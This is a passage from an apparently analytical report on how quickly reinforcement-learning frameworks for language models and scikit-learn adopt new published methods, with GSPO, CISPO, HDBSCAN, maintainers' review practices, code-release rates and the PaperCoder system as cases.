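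Frameworks sometimes remove methods they have included. TRL removed three of the 37 methods and AReaL removed another. One of these four, DPPO, is still in verl, but no framework has the other three, so 34 methods remained available in October 2026. Inclusion also doesn't always mean that outsiders wanted the method. For 12 of the 37, only the method's own authors committed the code. For 18, someone who was not an author added the method to at least one framework. Pan could not determine whether an outsider had done so for the remaining seven.

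The overall rate mixes old papers with new ones. Frameworks have included 31 of 769 general methods from 2025, or 4 per cent, but only 6 of 829 from the first half of 2026, or 0.7 per cent. Part of this gap exists because the newer methods have had less time to be included, so the cohorts below give every method the same 180 days.

### Thirty days to the first framework

The catalogue holds 54 methods first described in 2025 or later, including some from papers outside the 37. Pan could date the first inclusion of 49 exactly, and the median lag after publication was 30 days. Fifteen of the 49 were in a framework within a week of publication, or before it. The middle half took between 4 and 73 days, and four methods took more than a year.

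These dates also contain an example of the false trend that unequal follow-up can create. The median lag is 35 days for methods from the first half of 2025 and 26 days for later ones, which looks like an acceleration. But six of the older methods took more than 180 days, and the newer ones have had less time to produce such late arrivals. If we count only inclusions within 180 days, the medians are 17 days for the older methods and 26 for the newer, so the acceleration disappears. (With 15 and 28 methods in the two groups, a slowdown would be just as rash a conclusion.)

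A practitioner usually works with one framework, and the 30-day median uses whichever of the seven was quickest for each method. The lags within each framework are mostly longer:

| Framework | Recent methods included | Of these, included there first | Median lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 30 | 21 | 25 |
| OpenRLHF | 9 | 3 | 34 |
| TRL | 24 | 16 | 35 |
| slime | 11 | 3 | 64 |
| ROLL | 12 | 4 | 99 |
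| NeMo-RL | 14 | 3 | 167 |
| AReaL | 14 | 4 | 170 |

AReaL has included 14 of the 54 methods, with a median lag of nearly six months. verl's median is lower than the overall 30 days because each framework's median covers only the methods it included. OpenRLHF's median lag is almost as short as verl's, but it has included only nine methods to verl's 30, so the lag and the number of methods have to be read together. Of the 54 methods, 38 have only ever been in one framework.

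These lags run until the code reached the main branch, while the PyTorch lags of 21 months for AdamW and 12 months for Muon run until a release. A few weeks' wait for a release would explain little of the difference.

### A growing supply and a flat intake

Pan grouped the general methods by the quarter in which they first appeared and counted those that a framework included within 180 days. The count was 5 of 72 methods (6.9 per cent) for the first quarter of 2025 and 5 of 386 (1.3 per cent) for the first quarter of 2026. At the 2025 rate, the 2026 count would have been about 27.

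Counting inclusions by the date on which they happened gives a different picture. Pan found that three general methods entered a framework for the first time in the opening quarter of 2025, and that ten did so in the last quarter of that year. The dates in the catalogue fill in the quarters between and after:

| Quarter | Methods published in the quarter and included within 180 days | Methods first included during the quarter, whatever their age |
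|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 5 | 3 |
| 2025, second | 6 | 4 |
| 2025, third | 7 | 6 |
| 2025, fourth | 7 | 10 |
| 2026, first | 5 | 9 |
| 2026, second | Too early to count | 3 |

Both columns are correct, but they group the same arrivals by different dates. Of the ten methods that arrived in the last quarter of 2025, four were published that quarter, four the quarter before, and two earlier. The middle column counts each method in the quarter it was published and omits any that took more than 180 days to arrive.

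Pan concludes that frameworks added more methods as the number of papers grew, but that the proportion of each cohort they included fell. The fall in the proportion is well supported, since every cohort had the same 180 days to be included. The growth in additions is less certain. The study counts only papers from January 2025 onward, so frameworks had one quarter of eligible papers to choose from at the start of the year and four by the end. Some of the rise from 3 to 10 additions would therefore have happened even if maintainers had worked at a constant pace. Two of the ten also came in a bulk release of code and may already have been in use inside the company for months. The count fell back to 3 in the second quarter of 2026, and all three of those methods were more than a year old.

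It is less clear why the share fell. Maintainers may have time to add only a limited number of new methods, however many researchers publish. Alternatively, the additional papers may have been weaker or more similar to one another, in which case frameworks adding methods at a constant rate could still have included most of the useful ones. Maintainers openly rejecting methods explains very little of the decline, because hardly anyone proposed the omitted methods to the frameworks.

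### GSPO and CISPO

Two methods from the summer of 2025 took very different times to reach a framework, although they repair the same piece of mathematics. The usual starting point is an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each answer with the others written for the same problem:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If two of four answers are right and the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The right answers get an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1, so training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

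Writing answers is slow, so developers use each batch for several updates. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. GRPO corrects for this by computing, for every token,

ratio = probability of the token now ÷ probability when the model wrote it

and multiplying the token's influence on the update by that ratio. It also sets limits on the ratio, a step called clipping. In a good answer, a token whose ratio has risen above a ceiling, say 1.2, stops influencing the update.

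Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that this correction is unsound because reweighting relies on averaging over many samples. Each position in an answer has only one token, so the ratios mostly add noise. They found that the noise builds up over long answers and can make a model collapse beyond recovery. Their method, GSPO, replaces the separate ratios with one for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose an answer with a positive advantage has three tokens with ratios of 0.5, 1 and 2. GRPO would give the first two tokens weights of 0.5 and 1 and drop the third for exceeding the ceiling. The geometric mean is 1, so GSPO gives all three a weight of 1. When GSPO clips, it drops the entire answer. A mean over thousands of tokens moves very little, so GSPO needs far tighter limits. Zheng and colleagues set the ceiling at 1.0004,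 compared with 1.27 for GRPO.

GSPO helps most with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. In one such model, a single update changed about 10 per cent of the sub-networks used for the same answer, which made the token ratios fluctuate widely. GRPO needed a workaround that recorded and replayed the old choices of sub-networks, while GSPO trained stably without it. These results come from GSPO's inventors, Alibaba's Qwen team, though they tuned GRPO's limits for the comparison.

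The first version of the GSPO paper is dated 24 July 2025. TRL added the method three days later, and verl, OpenRLHF, ROLL and slime all had it within a week. NeMo-RL added it later, removed it the next day and restored it four days after that with corrected tests. AReaL's documentation page for the method, *Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO)* (Li, 2025), was last updated on 30 October. All seven frameworks have it today. Another 43 papers proposed general methods in July 2025, but methods from only two of them were added to any of the seven frameworks.

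A TRL user can turn on GSPO with one setting but needs several more to reproduce the published setup, including the tight limits. Hugging Face warns that the method has almost no effect unless training uses each batch of answers for more than one update. A user could therefore turn it on, see no change and conclude that it doesn't work.

CISPO first appeared in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report for a large open-weight model from the company MiniMax. MiniMax's researchers noticed that clipping removed words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark the point where a chain of reasoning changes direction. Before this training, the model rarely uses these words, so their probabilities rise by a large factor once training begins to favour them, and clipping then excludes them from the remaining updates on that batch. CISPO caps the ratio but keeps the token, so with a cap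 of 1.2, the third token in the example above would count with a weight of 1.2 instead of dropping out. In the company's own test on a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO did as well as DAPO in half the training steps.

MiniMax published CISPO on 16 June 2025, more than five weeks before GSPO, but the earliest trace of it in any of the seven frameworks is from 29 October. The lag was at most 135 days and may have been much shorter, because the code had no public history before that date. TRL added CISPO later, in a commit named after the comparison by Khatri and colleagues. Six frameworks now include it.

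Before TRL's decision, Khatri and colleagues compared the methods independently of the inventors of both GSPO and CISPO. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on training runs, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters. For each method, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rate as computing grew, to separate how fast the method improves a model from the ceiling it eventually reaches. GSPO and CISPO both had much higher ceilings than DAPO, and CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training, so better results can't explain GSPO's head start.

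Presentation may have mattered, since GSPO had its own paper, with the method's name in the title, while CISPO was one part of a long report about a model with an unusual architecture. It may also be that more maintainers follow the Qwen team's work. Two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

CISPO is one of the most widely included techniques in the catalogue, but it isn't among the 37 general methods because it comes from a model report. Eight papers fall outside the definition for this reason. Adding them gives 45 out of 1,606, or 2.8 per cent.

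GSPO gained quick acceptance without confirmation of the theory behind it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual rationale, that a correction should apply to the whole answer because the score does. But *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment that removed the ratio as a weight and kept only the clipping of whole answers. The learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped, so the clipping may account for all of GSPO's benefit. Another drawback, according to *HISPO* (2026), is that GSPO treats a long chain of reasoning as a single unit and doesn't distinguish between its parts.

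### What set the included methods apart

Pan compared the 31 included general methods from 2025 with 150 omitted ones drawn at random from the same quarters. Readers recorded each paper's features without knowing whether its method was included. Each row leaves out papers that don't report that feature.

| Feature of the paper | Included | Omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a model with at least 30 billion parameters | 41% | 10% |
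| Changed a coefficient, clip, mask or weight in the existing formula | 29% | 9% |
| Added a new training stage or model | 26% | 53% |
| Had an author from industry | 90% | 64% |
| Came from a company that maintains one of the frameworks | 32% | 15% |
| Set out to fix a training failure that someone had observed | 84% | 70% |
| Tested the method in more than one domain | 55% | 48% |
| Linked to training code | 44% | 44% |

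The largest gap is in model size, and it remains when Pan removes every paper from big companies. Their influence could otherwise have explained the gap, since they can afford large models and also run several of the frameworks. Among the remaining papers, 6 of the 19 included ones trained a large model, compared with 9 of the 119 omitted ones. The companies also did not mainly include their own work. Of the 37 included papers, 11 came from a company that maintains a framework, and only 6 of these are in that company's own framework.

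Several explanations are possible. Maintainers may trust a result more when it comes from a large model. Large runs may also expose the failures that framework users worry about, since most of the widely included methods address problems that appear in long or large runs. Or the teams with the most computing power may simply be better known.

Training a large model did not guarantee that a method would be included. If the sample is representative, roughly 73 of the 738 omitted methods from 2025 came with a model of that size, compared with 12 of the included ones. That would mean the frameworks left out about six in seven methods with large-scale evidence.

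The second gap, between forms of change, is consistent with how easily the frameworks can accommodate each form. A new limit on a ratio needs one more setting, whereas a new training stage may affect how the whole program runs. But smaller changes to a method didn't always take less code. Pull requests for changed coefficients had a median of 88 changed lines, compared with 80 for new terms in the formula and 141 for new stages or models.

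Users may also need a framework less for some kinds of method. Frameworks included 10 of 187 methods that concern clipping, corrections for stale answers or averaging the training signal, but only 4 of 554 that concern which answers to generate and how to assign credit within them. Users can often add methods of the second kind to their own scripts, where this study would not find them.

The equal figures for code release are surprising, since working code ought to save a maintainer effort. They are also uncertain. With about 30 papers in the included group, the true share could plausibly be between 27 and 62 per cent, and code release was one of the two features on which the readers disagreed most when they checked each other's work. The result shows that public code is not enough to get a method included, but the count could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

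The two large gaps call for similar caution because Pan singled them out after seeing all the results. They had the largest ratios among features found in at least five papers of each group. The more features a study compares, the more likely it is that one of them differs by chance. The gap in model size (12 of 29 papers against 14 of 141) is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the number of features compared. The gap in the form of the change rests on nine included papers and needs to be confirmed with new data.

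### Whether the omitted methods were any good

The count doesn't show whether the 1,561 omitted methods work, or how much practitioners lose by using only what a framework offers. The study by Khatri and colleagues gives some reason to think they lose little. It found that many popular changes affect how quickly a model improves but don't move its ceiling much. For example, Dr. GRPO, which six frameworks include, recommends not dividing by the standard deviation, but this gave similar results to dividing by that of the group or the whole batch. Calculating the model's last layer at higher precision, a numerical fix rather than a new algorithm, produced one of the largest gains, raising the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Their final recipe uses only existing techniques, and it outperformed the four established recipes they compared it with.

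This shows that a few well-chosen techniques can improve results substantially, and that a technique can be in most frameworks without making much difference. But Khatri and colleagues chose techniques that were already prominent, so their results are very weak evidence about the hundreds of methods that no framework has included. A fair test would compare randomly chosen omitted methods with included ones, with equal care over the settings. The first round of comparisons in their study took around 4,000 GPU-hours per run, so running just 50 omitted methods once each would take about 200,000.

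It is also unclear how far the figures apply beyond reinforcement learning for language models. The field was growing unusually fast (the number of new general methods per quarter rose more than fivefold in a year), and its frameworks exist partly to let users swap one training formula for another. Both conditions favour short lags for the methods that frameworks include, while the rapid growth in new methods lowers the inclusion rate. In a slower field with an older general-purpose library, the lags could be much longer and the inclusion rate higher or lower.

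## Maintainers' rules and the public record of review

scikit-learn is an older general-purpose library, begun in 2007, for standard techniques such as regression, decision trees and clustering. Its maintainers normally won't consider a method until three years after publication. That is about 36 times the 30-day median lag among methods that reached a reinforcement-learning framework. A study that followed papers for only 180 days, as Pan did, would see almost nothing new reach scikit-learn.

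The scikit-learn maintainers' rule of thumb for accepting new algorithms, given in the project's *Frequently Asked Questions*, is "at least 3 years since publication, 200+ citations, and wide use and usefulness". The wording has not changed since at least version 0.23, released in 2020. The maintainers make an exception for techniques that clearly improve a widely used method, for example by making it faster. These have a better chance if they add no new settings and benchmarks plainly show the gain. FlashAttention had both advantages, and it reached PyTorch much sooner than AdamW.

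A method must also fit the library's interface, in which the user trains a model on a table of numbers and then uses it to produce predictions or a transformed table. The maintainers consider deep learning and reinforcement learning out of scope for this reason, so Muon and GSPO could not be added however long ago they were published.

### What maintainers take on

In their *Contributing* guide, scikit-learn's maintainers ask contributors to submit tests along with their code, an explanation in the user guide of how running time and memory use grow with the data, and often benchmarks. Two core developers have to approve the change. Contributors are expected to help maintain the code at first, but many lose interest long before it stops needing maintenance, and volunteers do much of the later work.

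The interface is a longer commitment, because renaming a setting or changing its default value can break existing programs that call the method. Maintainers usually support the old form alongside the new one for a while. The maintenance burden also grows faster than the number of features, because features interact. Ten features make 45 pairs that could conflict, and 20 make 190.

Some libraries limit this commitment by releasing new code as experimental, but scikit-learn rarely does. Many people start using an addition as soon as it comes out, which makes early mistakes hard to correct.

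Meeting the rule of thumb may not be enough. In September 2023, Hrg (2023) proposed on the project's mailing list that scikit-learn add eight evolutionary algorithms for choosing which variables a model should use. The algorithms came from a preprint posted that March, and one of its authors had already promised to add his team's algorithm to the library as soon as possible. Varoquaux (2023), one of scikit-learn's founders, quoted the rule in reply and added that the bar was now even higher, because the team was prioritizing good documentation and better support for dataframes (tables with named columns) over new algorithms. When he announced version 1.9, Varoquaux again put improvements to existing methods first.

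### HDBSCAN and the separate package

HDBSCAN is a clustering method that sorts data into groups without labelled examples. It builds on an older method, DBSCAN, which puts points in the same group if they have enough neighbours within a fixed radius. Suppose a map shows two villages, each with houses 20 metres apart, on either side of a field 100 metres wide. Several kilometres away is a group of farms 300 metres apart. With a radius of 50 metres, DBSCAN finds both villages but treats the farms as stray points. With a radius of 350 metres, it finds the farms but merges the villages. HDBSCAN runs DBSCAN over a range of radii and keeps the most stable groups (McInnes, 2017, *hdbscan*).

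Campello, Moulavi and Sander published the HDBSCAN method in 2013. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the repository for the Python package hdbscan dates from 22 April 2015. The upload record for scikit-learn-contrib's *HDBSCAN* lists version 0.1 on 10 October 2015 and 12 more versions by mid-December. scikit-learn added its own implementation in version 1.3.0, which du Boisberranger announced on 30 June 2023 in *scikit-learn 1.3.0 release*.

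The method therefore took about ten years to reach scikit-learn, but Python users could install it after two or three. The package has the same interface as scikit-learn's own clustering methods, so switching to it takes an installation command and a change to a line or two of code. People who used only scikit-learn, out of habit or because their employer restricted which packages staff could install, had to wait until 2023.

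The three-year rule explains little of this delay, since the paper was three years old by 2016. Perhaps a good separate package made inclusion less urgent. The version that scikit-learn adopted lacked a few of the package's features. Unlike the package, scikit-learn counts a point as one of its own neighbours, so a user who had set the minimum to 5 in the package must set it to 6 in scikit-learn to get the same groups. Work on scikit-learn's implementation has continued, and a contributor changed one of its default values in September 2025, more than two years after the release.

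The package now belongs to scikit-learn-contrib, a collection of separately maintained projects that work with scikit-learn. Its organizers recommend it for methods from the latest conference papers. Projects must have documentation, tests and an open licence and pass an automated compatibility check, but they don't need citations. The most popular methods can eventually move into scikit-learn, as HDBSCAN did.

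The organizers expect to accept a suitable project within a few days, whereas a pull request to scikit-learn itself tends to take weeks or months to review. But Ecosyste.ms lists a request to add a package of decision-tree models that was still open after more than a year and 35 comments. The collection is small, with about 15 projects in its public list. Membership mainly brings visibility and help from other volunteers, and users can install a package before it joins. In August 2016, people could already install hdbscan with one command, while its *Clustering based on density with variable density clusters* page still pointed to McInnes's personal repository.

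### Other routes for new methods

PyTorch's unstable label lets its maintainers change a feature's interface after release. The reinforcement-learning frameworks limit their commitment to a method in other ways. Pan reports that TRL's maintainers ask for tests, documentation and an entry in the manual's index of papers. They add an option to the main trainer only if they see demand for it, judged by the number of requests and reactions. In one discussion they also considered whether other frameworks had the method. They put newer trainers in an experimental folder. verl collects many methods as example recipes. slime's maintainers keep their main repository for changes that automated tests or routine training runs can check, and direct other methods to separate repositories.

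These arrangements make mistakes easier to undo. The methods that TRL and AReaL later removed were all experimental trainers or recipes, and removing such code breaks fewer programs than removing part of the main trainer would.

The developers of combo, a library that combines the predictions of several models, have a softer version of scikit-learn's rule. In their *Frequently Asked Questions*, they ask for two years and 50 citations, but they waive this for authors who commit to maintaining their own code for at least two years. The waiver suggests that the waiting period is partly meant to protect against abandoned code, as well as to test whether the method works.

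### The proposals that frameworks received

Maintainers' rules matter only for methods that somebody proposes. To count those methods, Pan downloaded all 26,960 issues (public threads for reporting a problem or asking for a feature), pull requests and discussions from the seven reinforcement-learning frameworks on 18 October 2026. Pan then searched them for each paper's full title, its identification number or a link to it.

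Of the 1,561 general methods that no framework had included, the first search found no mention of 1,500. Another 21 appeared only in passing, for example in a list of related projects. The other 40 had been proposed, 25 with a pull request and 15 with only a request that someone else write the code. A further search by method name found eight more proposals and lowered the share of methods without a mention from 96 to 95 per cent. Some maintainers may have discussed the unmentioned methods in private chats or companies' internal repositories, which leave no public trace.

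Maintainers declined or redirected proposals for only 12 of the 1,561 methods. Ten of those decisions came from TRL, whose maintainers mentioned the burden of maintenance in nine and low demand in eight.

The 40 methods account for 48 threads because people proposed some of them to more than one framework. The table below compares these proposals with the pull requests that added recent methods. Pan counted people as maintainers if they had already merged a pull request in the same framework. This misses reviewers without the right to merge and includes some people who have since left.

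| Framework | Merged pull requests opened by a maintainer | Median days from opening to merge | Proposals for omitted methods | Still open | Declined or redirected | Closed as inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 1 of 27 | 10 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 7 |
| TRL | 13 of 23 | 5 | 18 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| slime | 6 of 7 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenRLHF | 4 of 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| NeMo-RL | 2 of 13 | 17 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
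| AReaL | 3 of 13 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

ROLL is missing because it publishes its code in batches without pull requests, and nobody had proposed any of the omitted methods there. In the remaining four proposals, either the proposer withdrew or someone closed the thread without comment. Two readers classified the outcomes independently and agreed on 40 of the 48, so the split between categories is approximate.

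verl's maintainers refused nothing, but of the 20 proposals they received, 12 are still open and 7 lapsed. For a proposer, the result is much the same as a refusal, except that it comes without a reason. One method, CFPO, met both kinds of treatment. TRL's maintainers declined it over tests and documentation, while pull requests for it in verl and OpenRLHF are still open without a reply from a maintainer.

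#### Waiting times

Of the 28 pull requests for omitted methods, 17 were still open when Pan collected the data and had been open for a median of 196 days. The pull requests that maintainers merged had been open for a median of 6.5 days.

The two figures measure different things, since the 6.5 days cover only successes and the 196 days are the median age of unfinished cases. If Pan had looked a month later and found the same 17 cases still open, that median would have been about 226 days. Some of the successes also came from maintainers adding methods themselves. In slime and OpenRLHF, maintainers opened most of the merged pull requests, and the median time to merge was less than a day.

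Outsiders can get a quick decision. Of the 27 pull requests that added methods to verl, 26 came from people who had never had a pull request merged there, and the median wait was ten days. A proposal usually moves within weeks if it interests a maintainer, but may otherwise sit for half a year or more.

The 88 merged pull requests and the 28 others don't show that frameworks accept three-quarters of what people send them, because the 28 include only methods that no framework ever accepted. A pull request that one framework ignored is in neither group if another framework had included the method.

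#### What reviewers objected to

Pan found that someone other than the proposer also raised a concern in 60 of the 88 successful pull requests, usually about the design or about missing tests and documentation. Proposers revised their code in 49, and 41 still had an unresolved concern when maintainers merged them.

Training results appeared in about 30 per cent of both the merged pull requests (26 of 88) and the others (9 of 28), which suggests that evidence that a method works had little effect on whether it was merged. NeMo-RL's reviewers were stricter than most and asked for results in 8 of its 13 merged pull requests.

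Merged and unmerged pull requests differed more in whether anyone other than the proposer replied. Half of the unmerged ones got no such reply, compared with 17 of the 88 merged ones. Maintainers probably opened and merged some of those 17 themselves.

### Too little attention or too little demand

One explanation for these results is that maintainers don't have enough time. The unanswered pull requests support this, since somebody had already written the code and was waiting for a reviewer. The maintainers of scikit-learn give the same reason for their slow reviews. Because of this shortage, they close pull requests without review if these appear to break the project's rules on AI-generated code.

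But a shortage of reviewers can directly explain only a small part of the omissions. If the frameworks had accepted every omitted method that anyone proposed in public, including the eight found by name, the number of included methods would have risen from 37 to 85, and the inclusion rate from 2.3 to 5.3 per cent.

The other explanation is that few people want the remaining methods. The researchers who proposed them could have opened an issue in a few minutes, and almost none did. The problems users report also match the ones researchers study rather poorly. Pan looked for reports of training failures in the threads opened since January 2025 and found 48. Twelve concerned a mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model, which can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Only 20 general methods address this problem, while 218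 address sparse reward, where the model succeeds too rarely to learn much. None of the 48 reports mentioned sparse reward. Frameworks have included 3 of the 20 methods and 4 of the 218.

This is suggestive, but people may not report a run that fails to improve, and 23 of the 48 reports described a collapse without naming a cause. A lack of requests is also weak evidence, because even popular methods attract few. The most requested technique, DAPO's dynamic sampling, drew eight requests in 21 months across the seven frameworks, six of which offer it. Only 22 of the 94 inclusions that came through a pull request followed an earlier request in the same repository. Contributors and maintainers mostly add methods without being asked, so they may also be passing over useful ones that nobody mentioned.

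The two explanations can also reinforce each other. An author who sees others' proposals go unanswered for six months has little reason to submit one. The record would then show no demand, even though the cause was a lack of attention. Many authors may have no strong reason to propose their methods anyway, since a published paper helps an academic career whether or not a framework includes the method.

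An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would pick omitted methods at random, write a sound pull request for each, and pay for extra reviewing time on half of them. If a shortage of reviewing time keeps methods out, many more in that half should be accepted, and users should then turn them on about as often as other optional methods. If low demand keeps methods out, reviewers would decline most of them, or accept them and few people would use them. A simpler check would be to count installations of the omitted methods' own packages, where these exist. Heavy use outside the frameworks would be evidence that maintainers were overlooking methods people want. A survey asking authors why they never proposed their methods would also help.

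### The case for waiting

If many new methods don't work as reported, a library that is slow to add them protects its users. Two well-known re-evaluations, both several years old, give this argument some support.

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural-network methods from leading conferences for recommending products or films. They could reproduce only 7 with reasonable effort, and simple older techniques, once properly tuned, often beat 6 of those 7. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim studied methods that train a model to place similar items close together, for instance to match photographs of the same product. Papers over the previous four years had claimed large gains, but a fair comparison showed marginal improvement at best.

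If a library's maintainers had quickly added every method in those papers, they would have taken on years of upkeep for very little benefit. They would also have made the methods seem more credible, since many users assume that anything in a major library has proven useful.

In a more recent example from reinforcement learning, a framework added Dr. GRPO four days before its preprint appeared in March 2025, and about seven months before the comparison by Khatri and colleagues cast doubt on one of the method's changes. If the maintainers had waited, they could have seen this result before deciding. The harm was probably small, because the change takes only a setting or two and users can leave it off.

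Someone still has to run a careful comparison during the waiting period, and in metric learning nobody did so convincingly for about four years, which is longer than scikit-learn's waiting period. Citations are weak evidence that a method works, because a paper gains them whenever later papers report beating its method, even if all the comparisons share the same flaw. Wide use is better evidence, since people tend to abandon a tool that keeps failing on their own data. But people need a way to use the method before the library includes it, such as the hdbscan package.

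Maintainers can also reject a sound method. The frameworks often add a penalty that keeps a model from drifting too far from its starting point. Tang and Munos showed in June 2025 that common ways of computing the penalty's gradient were wrong. Pan found that a NeMo-RL developer implemented their correction that month but withdrew it because experiments showed no gain. A year later, another change made the corrected gradient standard for every NeMo-RL run that uses the penalty. As with Gomory's cuts, an early test gave a reasonable basis for leaving out a method that the software later adopted.

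## Authors' code, and tests of AI systems that turn papers into code

Somebody has to write code for a method before a library can include it. Authors have often already written some for their own experiments, and AI systems can now write much of it from the paper alone. Either ought to bring methods into libraries sooner, but a shortage of code may not be what keeps methods out. Pan found that authors had released training code equally often for included and omitted methods.

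### How often papers come with code

Estimates vary widely even for one conference in one year. For NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, the 2019 estimates range from a little over 40 per cent of papers to 74.4 per cent.

Zhou, Brunke and colleagues (2023), in *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*, searched each paper for links to GitHub and looked up the remaining titles on Papers with Code, an index that matched papers to repositories. By their count, the share of NeurIPS papers with code rose from 27.6 per cent in 2016 to 49.1 per cent in 2018. It reached 69.7 per cent in 2019, the year the organizers introduced a reproducibility checklist and encouraged authors to submit code, and stayed above 60 per cent through 2021. The shares also rose at leading conferences in robotics and control, but only to about 5 per cent and 2.6 per cent. Roboticists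 often write code for their own laboratory's hardware, and control is traditionally a theoretical field.

A GitHub link in a paper may lead to somebody else's software. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Analysis of Available Source Code of Top Artificial Intelligence Conference Papers*, trained a language model to identify authors' own code from the sentences around links, because authors announce their own code in different words from those they use to credit other people's. By this stricter method, just over 40 per cent of NeurIPS papers in 2019 linked to their authors' own code. Across ten AI conferences, the share rose from about 5 per cent in 2010 to about 35 per cent in 2019. About 8 per cent of the links no longer led to any code.

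The lowest recent figure for the share of papers with code is 19.5 per cent, for papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2024. This is a large undercount, because Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Paper2Code*, counted only papers with a GitHub link in the abstract. Many authors put the link in the body of the paper or on a project page, and some use other hosting sites. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, searched the full text and found code for 49 per cent of papers at the same conferences that year.

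In their count, a language model picked the link most likely to lead to the authors' own code, a program tried to copy the repository, and the language model then read the files. At NeurIPS 2021, the language model found a likely link in 1,544 of 2,334 papers (66 per cent). The program could copy 1,121 repositories, and only 897 of these, or 38 per cent of all papers, had code for training or testing a model. The estimate by Zhou and colleagues for that year, above 60 per cent, is close to the share with a link, but 38 per cent is a better guide for someone who wants to run the code.

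Hicsonmez and colleagues report a marked fall in 2025 at all five conferences they studied. The table divides their counts by the number of accepted papers. CVPR and ICCV are computer-vision conferences, and ICCV takes place every other year, so its 2024 columns show figures for 2023.

| Conference | Any code, 2021 | Any code, 2024 | Any code, 2025 | Training code, 2024 | Training code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
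| CVPR | 39.1% | 46.2% | 44.1% | 43.2% | 38.7% |
| ICCV | 42.1% | 47.9% | 41.0% | 46.0% | 35.0% |
| ICLR | 47.7% | 52.2% | 51.3% | 48.6% | 45.2% |
| ICML | 31.3% | 43.7% | 44.5% | 40.2% | 39.4% |
| NeurIPS | 38.4% | 50.9% | 49.3% | 47.1% | 36.4% |

The share of papers with any code fell clearly only at ICCV. It rose slightly at ICML, and the small fall at ICLR disappears if we divide by the number of papers the researchers managed to download. The share with training code fell at all five conferences, by about 11 percentage points at ICCV and NeurIPS. The drop in training code matters more for libraries, because code that only runs a finished model doesn't contain the optimizer or the formula used to train it.

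Part of the fall may come from unequal follow-up, which can also make libraries appear to be speeding up. Authors often promise code and release it months later. Hicsonmez and colleagues looked up citations in January 2026. If they copied the repositories at about the same time, authors had only about a month after NeurIPS 2025 and three months after ICCV to release their code. These two conferences had the largest falls. At NeurIPS, the number of repositories that the program failed to copy also rose from 858 to 2,067 in a year. Some may still have been private, or the model may have picked more wrong links. Repeating the count for the 2025 papers a year later would show whether authors are really releasing less code.

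Released code seldom grows into software that many people maintain. Bhatia, Eghan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a change taxonomy for machine learning pipelines*, studied 1,346 repositories linked to research papers and their 67,369 forks, which are copies made under other users' accounts. Users changed the code in only 9 per cent of the forks. They sent changes back from 42 per cent of these, or about 4 in every 100 forks overall, and the maintainers of the original repositories accepted about half. The changes users kept to themselves mostly adapted the code to their own data or tuned its settings. The data are from 2019 and miss anyone who downloaded the code without forking it, but they suggest that a research repository rarely acquires the general interface and tests that a library needs, so whoever proposes the method to a library still has to write them.

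### How PaperCoder writes a repository

Seo and colleagues built a system called PaperCoder for papers whose authors have released no code. Papers explain ideas to people and leave out much that a programmer has to decide, such as which files to create. PaperCoder makes these decisions by calling a language model in three stages:

1. In the planning stage, the model summarizes what it has to implement, lists the files and draws diagrams of how they fit together. It then orders the files so that each comes after the ones it depends on, and writes a configuration file for settings such as the learning rate.
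2. In the analysis stage, it goes through the files and writes down what each must do, what goes in and out, and which details of the paper apply.
3. In the coding stage, it writes the files one at a time in the planned order, with the paper, the plan and all the earlier files as input.

The order of the files mattered. On papers from ICML, a model that wrote the whole repository in one step scored 3.28 out of 5. Adding a general plan raised the score to 3.40, adding the diagrams lowered it to 3.13, and adding the file order raised it to 3.60. The full system scored 3.72 and cost less than a dollar per paper on average.

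Those scores came from o3-mini, an OpenAI model that PaperCoder also used to write the code. The model compared each repository with the authors' own, listed the components it should contain, criticized each one and gave an overall score from 1 to 5. In a second version, it had only the paper and the generated code. Seo and colleagues also asked first authors to rank unlabelled repositories for their own papers. The authors preferred PaperCoder's in 22 of 25 cases, and 92 per cent said it would make reproducing their work easier than starting from scratch. Their scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the model's when it had the official code.

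The judge ranks repositories well but seems to score them too generously. Given only the paper, it scored PaperCoder's repositories about 4.7 and the authors' own about 4.8, even though the authors' contained more than twice as much code. In another test, the researchers deleted the methodology section from 30 papers before giving them to PaperCoder. The average score fell only from 4.26 to 3.75, so a repository can get most of its score from standard parts that any competent programmer could guess.

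The papers were also easier than average. All 90 in the main test had official code, none of it very long. Seo and colleagues chose the 30 from each conference whose code another language model rated highest. Even so, papers on reinforcement learning and control were among the lowest-scoring groups.

Only 4 of the 90 repositories ran without an error on the first attempt. Most of the failures came from missing packages or faulty imports, which are easy to fix. The researchers repaired five repositories by hand, changing an average of 0.81 per cent of the lines, and four of these then reproduced at least some of the published results. In the fifth, the model failed to train properly, probably because PaperCoder had written the wrong loss function. The researchers attribute the error to the paper, which described the function too simply. For a library, such a mistake is worse than a missing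 package, because the program runs without warning that the method is wrong.

### PaperBench and later tests

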